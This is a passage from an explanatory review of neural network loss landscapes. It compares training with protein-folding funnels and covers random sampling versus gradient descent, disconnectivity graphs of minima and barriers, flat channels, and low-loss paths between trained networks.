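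SGD therefore finds solutions that are unusually good among those that fit, at least with 16 examples. Pakman and colleagues tested whether this remains true with more data. They used 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, and networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Guessing weights at random would be impractical at this size, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy.

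The algorithm takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination and usually rejects a move to a much more common one. Each visit to a combination raises the estimate for that combination, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of weight settings for each one. The largest case took 645 hours on a workstation with several graphics processors.

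For the smallest of their networks on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The advantage of gradient descent also shrank with more training images in most of the other cases, but for a deeper network on the same digits it grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. Pakman and colleagues use the general decline to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with that of Yang and colleagues (2026). Yang and colleagues sampled networks using much more training data and found that typical solutions often did as well as those found by SGD, or better.

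These counts also give a rough estimate of how many guesses random sampling would need. At 600 images the typical fitting network gets a quarter of new images wrong, so each further image still rules out about a quarter of the remaining solutions. Going from 300 to 600 images would multiply the number of guesses by at least about 10^37. That is much less than the factor of 10^300 for pure chance, but still far more guesses than any computer could make. The random walk doesn't need this many because it changes a few weights at a time and compares the result with what came before. Chiang and colleagues also trained on larger sets without gradients, by changing one weight at a time or by searching near the best setting so far. Such methods succeed only if small changes give some indication of where better settings are, and on a golf-course landscape they give none.

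Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, attribute the success of guessing to the network's design. With common designs, most random weights produce simple functions, which often work on new data if they fit the training data. Guessed networks still did well when the researchers changed the loss function, but not when they used a design without the bias toward simple functions. They therefore consider the phrase "loss landscapes" slightly misleading as an explanation.

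Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured how the volumes of minima change with the amount of training data. With little data, some minima that work well on new examples occupy such small volumes that training is unlikely to find them. With more data, these minima become large relative to the others. A network's landscape therefore depends on its training set, whereas a protein's depends on its sequence and surroundings.

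### Comparing functions instead of weights

Different weights can compute the same function, so a fair comparison between SGD and random sampling should count functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained it to tell odd from even on 10,000 handwritten digits and stopped each run once the network classified them all correctly. They then recorded the labels it gave to 100 other digits and treated each distinct list of labels as a function. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists.

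Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times from different random starts. To compare this with random sampling, they could not keep drawing random weights until a set happened to fit 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process instead. This is a probability distribution over functions, and random networks with infinitely wide layers follow it exactly. The researchers adjusted the distribution to the training data directly, without trying any weights, and drew a million functions from it.

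The two methods found largely the same functions. The 913 they had in common accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of each method's results. The average error on the 100 digits was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other networks and for images of clothing and film reviews, and concluded that SGD is not the main reason networks generalize.

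This agrees with the trend in Pakman and colleagues' results, since 10,000 images is far more than 600. But the two experiments are hard to combine because one used very wide networks with ordinary weights and the other small networks with two-valued weights. Mingard and colleagues also approximated the random side of their comparison.

For Levinthal's question, the more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only functions that already fit. In symbols, the probability of drawing function f, given that it fits the training set S, is

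P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the chance that they fit the training set at all. Levinthal's argument concerns P(S). Dividing by it removes the rarity of solutions from the comparison. SGD and random sampling can therefore agree closely about which solution is likely even if one takes minutes to find it and the other would take longer than the age of the universe.

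### The odds of drawing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated such odds for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Starting from the trained model, they measured how far they could move its weights before its behaviour changed noticeably. They set the limit at an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of 0.01 nats between the original and altered models' predictions.

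From the trained weights they picked a random direction u and found the distance r(u) at which the model reached this limit. If n is the number of weights, the volume of the region within the limit is

volume = (A/n) x average of r(u)^n

where A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. In two dimensions A is the circumference 2π, and if r is the same in every direction the formula gives the familiar area πr². To turn volume into probability, Scherlis and Belrose weighted each point by how likely the model's random starting distribution was to produce it.

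The estimated chance of drawing Pythia 31M at random is one in 10^360,000,000. That is almost twelve powers of ten for each of the model's weights, compared with one for each of the protein's rotations in Levinthal's 10^300.

The estimate is uncertain by an enormous factor. The formula raises r to the power n, so a direction in which the region extends 1 percent further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much. The few directions in which the region extends furthest can hold nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled flatter directions more often, using information that common training methods already record, and corrected the formula for the uneven sampling. This gave larger and probably more accurate volumes, but they say it is still unclear how close these are to the true values.

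The estimate also covers only models that behave almost exactly like this one, so it isn't the share of all good settings. Going by the scaling that Scherlis and Belrose observed, allowing a hundred times more difference in behaviour, up to 1 nat, would remove about 31 million of the 360 million zeros. Counting equivalent copies of the model would also make little difference. Even the 10^55,109 reorderings of ResNet50, a much wider image classifier, would remove only 55,109 zeros. Models with different behaviour but equally low loss could matter more, but nobody has counted them.

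A tiny chance of finding good weights by random sampling would not show that training is hard. In a round bowl with 31 million dimensions, the chance that a random point lies within a millionth of the bowl's radius from the centre is one in 10^186,000,000, yet gradient descent gets that close in 62 steps.

During training the estimated volume shrank, quickly at first and then roughly exponentially. Scherlis and Belrose also trained image classifiers to fit their training data but do badly on certain held-out images. These classifiers had smaller volumes than normal ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, later reported negative results when it used volume to study which solutions training tends to find, and it doesn't plan to continue.

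Random guessing can work well once gradient descent has done most of the search. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that adds random noise to the weights of a trained language model with 7 billion weights, keeps the versions that do best on a task, and combines their answers by majority vote. The method then trains a single model to imitate the combination and repeats the process. The resulting model scored 92.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and beat several standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. Improvements on such a task must therefore be fairly common near the trained weights. The result gives little evidence about how common good settings are near random weights, where training a language model begins.

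### Solutions that gradient descent cannot reach

A physics study by Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, comes closest to treating a network as a protein. Their network has 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden units, and each hidden unit reads its own 20 inputs, giving 1,000 weights to train. The output unit adds the results of some hidden units and subtracts those of the others in a fixed pattern, and the sign of the total is the answer. Since no two hidden units read the same inputs, different solutions are not just copies of each other with the hidden units reordered.

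The inputs and labels are both random numbers, so the network can only memorize them. The difficulty of memorizing them depends on the number of examples per weight. Gradient descent, using all the examples at every step, fits them perfectly up to about 1.8 per weight, or 1,800 examples. According to an earlier theoretical calculation for very large networks of this kind, solutions exist up to about 2.65 per weight, so between those limits gradient descent fails to find solutions that exist.

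This gap resembles the case of an amino acid chain that has a lowest-energy state but cannot reach it in a reasonable time. It also shows that the existence of solutions does not explain why training succeeds. However, the lower limit applies to gradient descent as Zambon and colleagues ran it, and another method might exceed it.

To examine the landscape just below that limit, they treated the loss, plus a small penalty for large weights, as an energy. They then sampled weights with probability proportional to exp(−energy/T), where T is an artificial temperature. A molecule's conformations follow the same distribution at a fixed temperature. Their sampling method gives the weights random velocities, lets them move for a while like a ball rolling without friction, and then accepts or rejects the new position according to the change in total energy. The gradient steers these moves, so they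 can be much longer than random ones.

Each sampling run started from a solution that gradient descent had found. Separate gradient descent solutions had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Below a temperature of about 0.18, the sampler stayed close to its starting solution and never reached the others. At higher temperatures it moved freely, but the network began to make mistakes on its training examples.

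The freezing looks like that of a protein below its glass temperature, except that a frozen protein is usually in the wrong shape, while all of these frozen networks classify every training example correctly. The experiment shows that the sampler could not leave the solutions it started from, but not that it would have failed to find one if it had started elsewhere.

### Spikes around a common centre

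Zambon and colleagues next looked for routes between the solutions, using a ratchet method borrowed from simulations of protein folding. Two copies of the network start from different solutions and move at random. When the distance between them exceeds the smallest they have reached, the method adds energy in proportion to the square of the excess. It adds nothing when they move closer than that. This lets the copies come together through their own random movement, without a force pulling them over barriers.

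The copies met without crossing any significant barrier and kept zero training error throughout. Straight lines between them did cross high barriers, so the low-energy routes must be curved. The meeting points had slightly lower energy than the original solutions (0.068 compared with 0.085) and were more similar to one another than the original solutions were. Zambon and colleagues then tied five copies to their common average and gradually strengthened the tie until all five came together. The resulting centres had even lower energy and a similarity of about 0.9.

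From this they infer that the low-energy region has a compact centre with long spikes, and that gradient descent stops on the spikes. The energy slopes gently toward the centre, and this slope is the closest thing to a funnel in the study. Gradient descent does not need to follow it, because the network already fits all its examples on a spike. The centre still has barriers, though they are lower. Entropy disfavours the centre, as it does a protein's native state. At intermediate temperatures the sampler stayed well away from the centre, apparently because it contains too few weight settings.

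With only 0.2 examples per weight, the sampler did not freeze at any temperature they tried, and at the lowest temperatures there was no barrier on the straight lines between sampled solutions. Not every pair of solutions is connected this way. In a calculation for very large networks with 0.1 examples per weight, Zambon and colleagues found that if two solutions are drawn with equal probability from all those that fit, the straight line between them still passes through weights that make errors. But each can be joined by an error-free straight line to certain especially robust solutions, which classify the training examples by a wide margin, so they call the whole set of solutions star-shaped.

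They repeated the numerical work near the limit using photographs of cats and dogs. Gradient descent could fit only about 820 of these with a similar network of 1,024 weights, or 0.8 per weight, so real images were harder to fit than random numbers. The spikes remained, but the centre was broader and the energy more uneven. This makes it less likely that the spikes arise only because the data were random, although the network is tiny and has only one hidden layer.

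### No single lowest state

The third requirement for a protein-style funnel was a single lowest state that is also the goal. Zambon and colleagues' network has many separate solutions that are not reordered copies of one another. Mingard and colleagues found hundreds of different functions that fit the same 10,000 digits, although a few tens of them were far more common than the rest. With the usual loss for classification, there may be no lowest point. Peleg and Hein explain that once a ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss toward zero without reaching it. A penalty on large weights, like the one Zambon and colleagues used, can create a lowest point, but in their experiments gradient descent stopped before reaching it.

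A network with a low training loss can also do badly on new data. LeNet could fit its few training examples and still misclassify every test image, and Pakman and colleagues' typical solutions for 30 digits got more than 70 percent of new digits wrong. Larger training sets, and the tendency of common network designs to favour simple functions, make a network that fits its training data more likely to do well on new data.

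Sampling measures how much of the space good settings occupy, but it can't show how gradient descent reaches them, because that depends on the slopes between them and the starting point. The randomness of SGD also differs from heat. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that its strength varies with direction and with the current weights, so the weights need not settle into the distribution that a fixed temperature would produce. SGD therefore may not have the trouble that the sampler has at low temperature. To learn whether the landscape guides SGD, researchers have to map the minima and the barriers between them.

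## Maps of minima and barriers in small networks

Chemists can often tell a molecule that folds from a liquid that turns into glass by mapping the low points of the energy landscape and the passes between them. *Energy landscapes for a machine learning application to series data* (Ballard, Stevenson and colleagues, 2016) maps small neural networks in this way, and *Perspective* (Ballard, Das and colleagues, 2017) extends the maps to handwritten digits. Both studies used the same programs that chemists use for molecules, so their maps can be compared fairly directly with those of proteins.

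### Finding the minima and the passes

The search for minima, called basin-hopping, starts from some setting of the weights and runs downhill until the slope is practically zero. It then changes the weights at random and runs downhill again. The search continues from the new minimum if it is lower, and if it is higher, moves there with a probability that depends on the difference in loss and on an artificial temperature. The program stores every distinct minimum it finds.

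Next, the program looks for transition states. A transition state is a saddle point from which the loss falls in both directions along one line and rises along all others, like a mountain pass. The program places a chain of points between two minima, links them with imaginary springs and lets the chain slide toward a lower route. It takes the highest points on the chain as candidates and refines each one by climbing along one direction while descending in all others, until the slope is zero. Finally, it follows the steepest way down from each side of the pass to see which two minima the pass connects.

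The two-weight network with loss (w_1 w_2 − 1)^2 has a pass at (0, 0), but its minima are not separate points, because the loss is zero everywhere on the curve w_1 w_2 = 1. Such flat directions complicate the search. Ballard and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularization, which removes many of them. Here the loss becomes

L = (w_1 w_2 − 1)^2 + λ(w_1^2 + w_2^2)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For λ between 0 and 1 there are now exactly two minima, at w_1 = w_2 = ±√(1 − λ), and the barrier between them is (1 − λ)^2. With λ = 0.01 the barrier is 0.98, and with λ = 0.5 it is 0.25. At λ = 1 both minima merge with the pass, and the only minimum left is at (0, 0), where the network always outputs zero. The penalty makes the landscape easier to map, but it also changes the landscape.

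### Reading a disconnectivity graph

A disconnectivity graph shows which minima are connected by paths along which the loss stays below a given height. Suppose a landscape has five minima, A to E, with losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table shows three invented ways of connecting them. Minima written together are connected below the height on the left, and commas separate those that aren't.

| Height | Single funnel | Two funnels | Glass |
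|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | A–B 2.5, B–C 3.5, C–D 4.5, D–E 5.5 | A–C 3.5, B–D 4.5, C–E 5.5, C–D 8.5 | A–D 6.5, B–E 7.5, C–D 8.5, D–E 9.5 |
| 10 | ABCDE | ABCDE | ABCDE |
| 9 | ABCDE | ABCDE | ACD, BE |
| 8 | ABCDE | ACE, BD | AD, BE, C |
| 7 | ABCDE | ACE, BD | AD, B, C, E |
| 6 | ABCDE | ACE, BD | A, B, C, D, E |
| 5 | ABCD, E | AC, BD, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | ABC, D | AC, B, D | A, B, C, D |
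| 3 | AB, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 1 | A | A | A |

In the graph, each minimum is a vertical line that starts at its loss, and two lines join at the height where their minima first belong to the same group. The single funnel looks like a trunk running down to A, with short side branches. A search that stops at E has to climb only 0.5 to reach D, and 0.5 again at each later stage.

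With two funnels, the trunk splits at 8.5 into one stem that ends at A and another that ends at B. A search that starts at D easily reaches B, but it must then climb 6.5 to reach A. In the glass, the trunk splits near the top into long branches. From every minimum except A, a search must climb at least 2.5 to reach a lower one, and from B it must climb 7.5. A real glass has an enormous number of such minima, arranged in nested groups.

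Röder and Wales (2022), in *The Energy Landscape Perspective*, expect one funnel for a protein that evolved to do one job and several for a protein with several jobs. The influenza protein hemagglutinin, which changes shape when the virus infects a cell, has two main funnels separated by a high barrier. One contains the shape before the change and the other contains the shape after it, so the protein works as a one-way switch.

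The graph records heights but not widths or distances. A round bowl has one minimum and no passes, so its graph is a single vertical line. A golf course that tilts very slightly toward its hole has the same graph, although a search there could take an extremely long time. These maps are therefore good evidence about traps but weaker evidence about whether the landscape slopes toward a solution from where training starts.

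### The first network maps

Ballard and colleagues first describe a network with a chemical task. Three atoms attract one another and settle into one of four arrangements, either a triangle or a line with any of the three in the middle. Given the three starting distances between the atoms, the network had to predict the final arrangement. It had one hidden layer, and training used either 500 or 5,000 examples. The search found:

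| Hidden units | Weights | Minima | Transition states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 52 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

The number of minima grew more than a hundredfold while the number of weights less than doubled. In molecules, the number of minima also rises rapidly as the number of atoms grows, so a large number of minima does not rule out a funnel.

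Networks at minima almost as low as the lowest one behaved much like the network at the lowest. When a network at a higher minimum was compared with the network at the lowest, exactly one of the two was wrong on 20 to 40 percent of the test cases. These small networks therefore have poor minima where a downhill search can stop.

In a version of the task with only two of the three distances, no other minimum did significantly better on 5,000 new cases than the one with the lowest training loss. A protein-style funnel requires this, since its lowest state is also the goal. But the training set also had 5,000 cases and the networks had only a few dozen weights, so a network was unlikely to fit its training data and fail on new data.

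Ballard and colleagues also calculated an equivalent of heat capacity, the heat needed to warm a material by one degree. Heat capacity peaks at temperatures where a material changes from one kind of state to another, as ice does when it melts. The network with three hidden units had several peaks, and the one at the lowest temperature came from competition between the network's two lowest minima. In a molecule, such a peak suggests competing structures, which can make the lowest-energy structure hard to find. The calculation treats every minimum as a smooth bowl, but Ballard and colleagues note that this fails for the largest peak, which depends on one unusually flat minimum.

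Their digit classifier was larger, with 784 inputs, 10 hidden units and about 8,000 weights, and they trained it on 1,000 images. They found 142 minima, all within a narrow range of loss, and the graph had a single funnel. The shortest route between two minima crossed about three passes on average and eight at most. A curve-fitting problem with only five adjustable numbers had 89 minima, of which 88 fitted the data badly, and the average route crossed six passes.

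The digit minima had similar error rates on 10,000 new images, between 13.3 and 16.2 percent. But the minima fell into groups, and networks from different groups misread different digits. Ballard and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to store everything in the images, so different minima stored different information. This funnel therefore leads to a set of solutions that perform about equally well but make different errors.

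### Spare units and weight penalties

Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) chose the XOR problem for *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* because it is small enough for a nearly complete search. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if they differ, so there are four examples to learn. The networks had one to six hidden units, or 7 to 32 weights, and the penalty strength λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.000001.

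At the weakest penalty, networks with one or two hidden units had some minima that did not solve XOR. With three or more, the only minimum that failed to fit all four examples was one where all weights are zero. Two hidden units can compute XOR, so one spare unit removed nearly all the bad minima. Spare units also add downhill directions. A network with six hidden units that uses only two of them to solve XOR is at a saddle point with four such directions. These results support the idea that overparameterization makes training easier, at least in this tiny case.

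A stronger penalty left fewer minima. With six hidden units and λ = 0.01, only two remained besides the all-zero one. Mehta and colleagues add that a stronger penalty generally makes it harder to climb from a lower minimum to a higher one. The penalty by itself is a round bowl centred on zero, so it may account for part of a funnel on such a map.

Most of their graphs omit the all-zero minimum because including it can change the vertical scale dramatically. At this minimum, the network gives each answer a probability of one half, so its loss without the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Leaving it out is strange when asking whether training gets stuck, because training usually starts from small random weights. But the omission may hardly matter in practice, since with one hidden unit the barrier out of this minimum was only 1.4 x 10^-11 high.

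The graphs also combine all minima with the same loss. The hidden units use tanh, so reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the units also leaves it unchanged, so a network with six hidden units can have up to 6! x 2^6, or 46,080, copies of each solution. A single funnel on the graph can therefore represent tens of thousands of separate funnels in weight space.

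### Deeper networks and scarce data

Verpoort, Lee and Wales (2020), in *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, asked how the map changes with the number of layers and the amount of data. They found a funnel when there were few layers or plentiful data. With many layers or scarce data, there were more minima, but they had similar losses and only low barriers between them. Verpoort and colleagues contrast this with the landscape of a structural glass, such as window glass, where minima form a hierarchy of groups.

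In the invented example, this would mean that all five minima had losses between 1 and 1.2 and every pass was at 1.3. The graph would have a long trunk with short branches at the bottom. A search could stop at any of the minima with a loss at most 0.2 above the lowest. Such a landscape has shallow traps, as a protein's does, but no one minimum is much lower than the rest. It explains why training doesn't end at a high loss better than it explains why training ends at one solution and not another.

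Verpoort, Lee and Wales, in *Why is the training of artificial neural networks so effective?*, use the same simple geometry to explain why it is surprisingly easy to find a batch size and learning rate that work, even though either can be too small or too large for efficient training. On a landscape full of deep traps, one would expect training to be more sensitive to these choices.

The result rests on three data sets, one that Verpoort and colleagues created for the study and two from a public collection. Mapping such landscapes also takes judgement. The search program settings in their archive, *Research data supporting "Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks"*, are only a starting point, and reproducing the results in full requires further adjustment by hand. Using a different approach, Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018) predict the opposite trend with depth in *Geometry of energy landscapes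 and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, with fewer minima and saddle points in deeper networks if the number of weights stays the same.

### What a barrier means without a temperature

Since training has no true temperature, a barrier's height alone doesn't show whether a run can cross it. In *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Niroomand and Wales (2023) say that the molecular idea of a barrier has no direct meaning in machine learning. A molecule must cross a pass to change from one stable shape to another, but a training run may go straight down into one minimum and stay there. They argue that passes still matter because they may determine which minimum the run falls into.

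The maps also use the loss over all the training examples, whereas SGD uses a different loss at each step. For XOR, the slope at the all-zero minimum is zero when averaged over the four examples, but on any single example the slope for the constant added to each output is plus or minus one half. SGD with one example per step would therefore keep moving at this point, which the map shows as a minimum. A low barrier on the map may not stop SGD, but checking this would require comparing the barrier's height with the size of these random movements.

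Niroomand and Wales studied what groups of minima have in common more than whether training succeeds. They mapped small networks with one hidden layer, including one that detects credit card fraud from 29 measurements. In the funnel with the lowest minimum, each of three weights from the same input had almost the same value at every minimum. Scrambling these weights cut the network's score from about 0.95 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling three random weights cut it only to about 0.90. In other groups of minima, different weights stayed nearly constant, so separate parts of the landscape can correspond to different ways of using the data. A landscape with several such funnels would resemble that of a protein with several functions more than that of a protein with a single native state.

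### Slices around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers usually examine only a slice through the landscape. In *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from a trained network and find the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. They measure the loss on a grid with 41 points in each direction, then record how low regions join as the permitted loss rises. A disconnectivity graph works the same way, but this method uses only the sampled points. They draw each low region as a basin whose width shows how many points it contains.

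They applied this to networks that learn to satisfy a physics equation for a wave moving at constant speed. At low wave speeds, the networks had small errors and funnel-like landscapes. At high speeds they failed, and their landscapes were flatter, rougher and more like bowls. At intermediate speeds, the landscape's shape varied from one random start to another, probably because some runs succeeded and others did not.

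The "funnel" here describes how quickly the loss rises when someone disturbs a trained network. Geniesse and colleagues explain that a network that satisfies the equation has a low loss, which a disturbance can raise a lot, while a failed network's loss is already high. The funnel may therefore be a result of successful training instead of its cause. The link between funnels and successful training was reversed in their second example, where networks outlined pets in photographs. The basins there were deeper when the learning rate was too small or too large, and shallower in between.

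A slice can also show minima that do not exist. On the line w_2 = −w_1, the loss (w_1 w_2 − 1)^2 becomes (1 + w_1^2)^2, which is lowest at zero. Anyone who looked only along that line would mistake the saddle point at (0, 0) for a minimum. Adding directions reduces this problem, but the number of loss measurements grows quickly. Three directions need 68,921 measurements, four need about 2.8 million and ten would need more than 10^16. Geniesse and colleagues stopped at four, where they saw many more minima and saddle points than with three, although the overall shape was similar.

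### Minima that are not there

Even a search in all directions can list points as minima when they aren't. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found long channels where the loss keeps falling, but so slowly that training appears to have stopped. In a channel, two hidden units develop nearly equal input weights, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

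The two units almost cancel, and what remains is useful. With one input x and a smooth function σ in each unit, the pair computes

[σ((w + ε)x) − σ((w − ε)x)] / (2ε)

where 2ε is the difference between their input weights. As ε shrinks, this approaches x multiplied by the slope of σ at wx. A single ordinary unit can't compute that function, known as a gated linear unit, though engineers sometimes build it into networks on purpose. The output weights are ±1/(2ε), so they are ±5 when ε is 0.1 and ±50 when ε is 0.01. The loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to ε². The move from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore removes 99 percent of the remaining excess, but the slope along the channel becomes about a thousand times smaller.

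Martinelli and colleagues trained many small networks with solvers that follow the downhill path very precisely. On every data set, a substantial share of runs ended in channels, and the share was larger when the function to be learned was rough. The solvers never stopped there, but 1/ε never exceeded a few hundred within a reasonable computing budget. In an example with four weights, SGD soon got stuck near the channel's entrance. Most of the runs that ended in channels still reached losses similar to those at ordinary minima.

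Some networks stopped on another kind of flat region, where two units act as one and the network computes exactly what a smaller network would. This happened in 10 to 30 percent of runs when the units had no added constants, but almost never when they did. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models too, but have not yet measured how common they are there. It is also an open question to what extent channels occur with ReLU units, whose function is not smooth.

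A penalty on large weights can close a channel, because the penalty grows with the output weights while each further step along the channel lowers the loss by less. In the four-weight example, the best solution lies at the infinite end of a channel, so even a small penalty would keep training from reaching it. Mehta and colleagues penalized all the weights, partly to exclude very flat regions from their maps. Their graphs therefore apply to training with such a penalty. Without one, some of the minima might be channels.

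## Low-loss paths between trained networks and from start to finish

When a network is too large for researchers to map its whole loss landscape, they can still measure the loss along a path between two points in weight space. Some paths join a network's starting weights to its trained weights, and others join two trained networks that started from different random weights.

### From starting weights to trained weights

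The simplest path is a straight line:

weights at a = (1 − a) x (starting weights) + a x (trained weights)

where a runs from 0 to 1. In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe measured the loss along this line for seven networks and met no significant obstacle. In most cases the loss simply fell. One image classifier had a wide but low barrier near the start, and another network had a poor local minimum on the line, which SGD went around. They concluded that these tasks are relatively easy to optimize.

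They also remarked that anyone who knew the correct direction could train a network with a single coarse search along a line. But nobody knows that direction when training starts. For the digit network with 42,200 weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of any given solution. On average, the best possible step in a random direction closes only about 1/84,000 of the distance to that solution.

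A falling loss on the line doesn't show that gradient descent would reach the solution. Suppose a two-weight network with loss (w_1 w_2 − 1)^2 starts at (0.5, −0.5). The loss falls steadily from 1.56 to 0 on the straight line to the solution at (1, 1). Yet gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves first to (0.375, −0.375) and continues toward the saddle point at (0, 0), where the loss is 1. This start is exceptional, since weights with slightly different magnitudes would eventually let the network escape. But researchers can draw the line only after they have a solution, and gradient descent need not follow it.

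Even a golf-course landscape passes the test, because the loss never rises on a straight line to the hole. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, found much the same flat profile in larger networks. He tested two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The loss on test images stayed near its starting value along most of the line. For ResNet-50, he measured the loss at 100 points, and it dropped only at the very end. All these networks had still trained to their usual accuracy, so SGD must have found a way down that lies off the line.

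Frankle also drew lines to the final weights from later points in training. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, lines crossed a barrier if they began at about step 16 of 62,560 or later, but the barrier disappeared for lines that began several thousand steps into training. The line from the initial weights may have no barrier because an untrained network's loss is already so high that it has little room to rise.

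Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, measured the loss along straight lines from unrelated random starts to the same trained network. When the loss fell along the line from the network's own start, it fell along these too. Taken literally, this is the overall slope that a funnel requires, but there may be a simpler explanation. Each point on such a line is a mixture of trained and random weights, and the random share shrinks along the way. The loss could therefore fall toward any good network, however it was found.

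One of their results explains part of the pattern. It applies when the loss is the squared distance between the network's outputs and their targets, and the trained network hits the targets exactly. As the weights move along the line, the outputs trace a curve. If that curve turns by less than 90 degrees in total, the loss must fall all the way along the line. Networks whose weights moved further during training tended to have output curves that turned more, and were more likely to have a barrier on the line.

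Such barriers did not make training hard. Lucas and colleagues studied small image classifiers with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. At a learning rate of 1, 24 classifiers reached a training loss below 0.1, and for 20 of them the loss rose somewhere along the straight line from the initial to the final weights. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, this happened for all 24 at a learning rate of only 0.03.

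The line doesn't predict how well a network will do on new data either. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found that training on less data lowered the barriers for individual layers but made the final network worse. In another experiment they started new runs from the top of a barrier, where the loss was higher than at a random start. These runs trained faster and ended with better accuracy than the originals. (The top of the barrier already contains a share of trained weights, which may have helped.)

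### Curved paths between solutions

A straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a region of high loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Halfway between two trained copies of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the error on new images reached 90 percent, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. This evidence alone would suggest that each solution lies in its own isolated valley.

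Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for curved routes between two minima with the nudged elastic band, the chain-of-points method from chemistry that Ballard and colleagues had used on small networks. Each point moves downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, because otherwise it would slide into one of the minima. The program keeps the points spread out along the chain and adds new ones where the loss between neighbours is too high. This gives an upper limit on the barrier, since a lower route may exist.

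They connected ten solutions for each of several network designs. On CIFAR-10, where an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3, some of the results were:

| Network | Training loss at the solutions | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the solutions | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| One convolutional layer, 96 channels | 0.332 | 0.390 | 17.9% | 19.3% |
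| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The rise in loss is about 0.1 for the smallest network and 0.002 for DenseNet-100. The deep networks' barriers look larger relative to the loss of the solutions themselves. The loss on the DenseNet path peaks at about five times its value at the ends, but that peak is still very low. In training, this network's loss first fell below that level after 205 of 266 passes through the data. In the ResNets and DenseNets, any two solutions shared at most 70 percent of their mistakes, so they were not merely reordered copies of each other.

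Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare units open such routes. Suppose a network needs hidden units A and B, and has a third unit C whose outgoing weight is zero. The following steps swap A and B without ever changing the output:

1. Change C's incoming weights until they equal B's. This has no effect, because nothing leaves C.
2. Shift B's outgoing weight gradually to C. Both units send the same signal, so the total stays constant.
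3. B is now free, so change its incoming weights to A's and shift A's outgoing weight to B.
4. A is now free, so do the same from C to A.

At the end, A and B have traded places and C is idle again. The smallest network that solves XOR has no spare unit, and every route between the two arrangements passes through a network that gets at least one example wrong. This agrees with the maps of XOR networks, where adding one spare unit removed nearly all the bad minima.

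Garipov and colleagues found low-loss paths with a simpler method. One of their curves has the form

(1 − t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1 − t) b + t^2 w_2

where w_1 and w_2 are the two trained networks, t runs from 0 to 1, and b is a third set of weights that bends the curve. To find b, the program picks a random t, computes the gradient of the loss at that point on the curve, and adjusts b to lower it. After many repetitions, the training loss and test error were nearly constant along the curve. Two straight segments with one bend worked as well.

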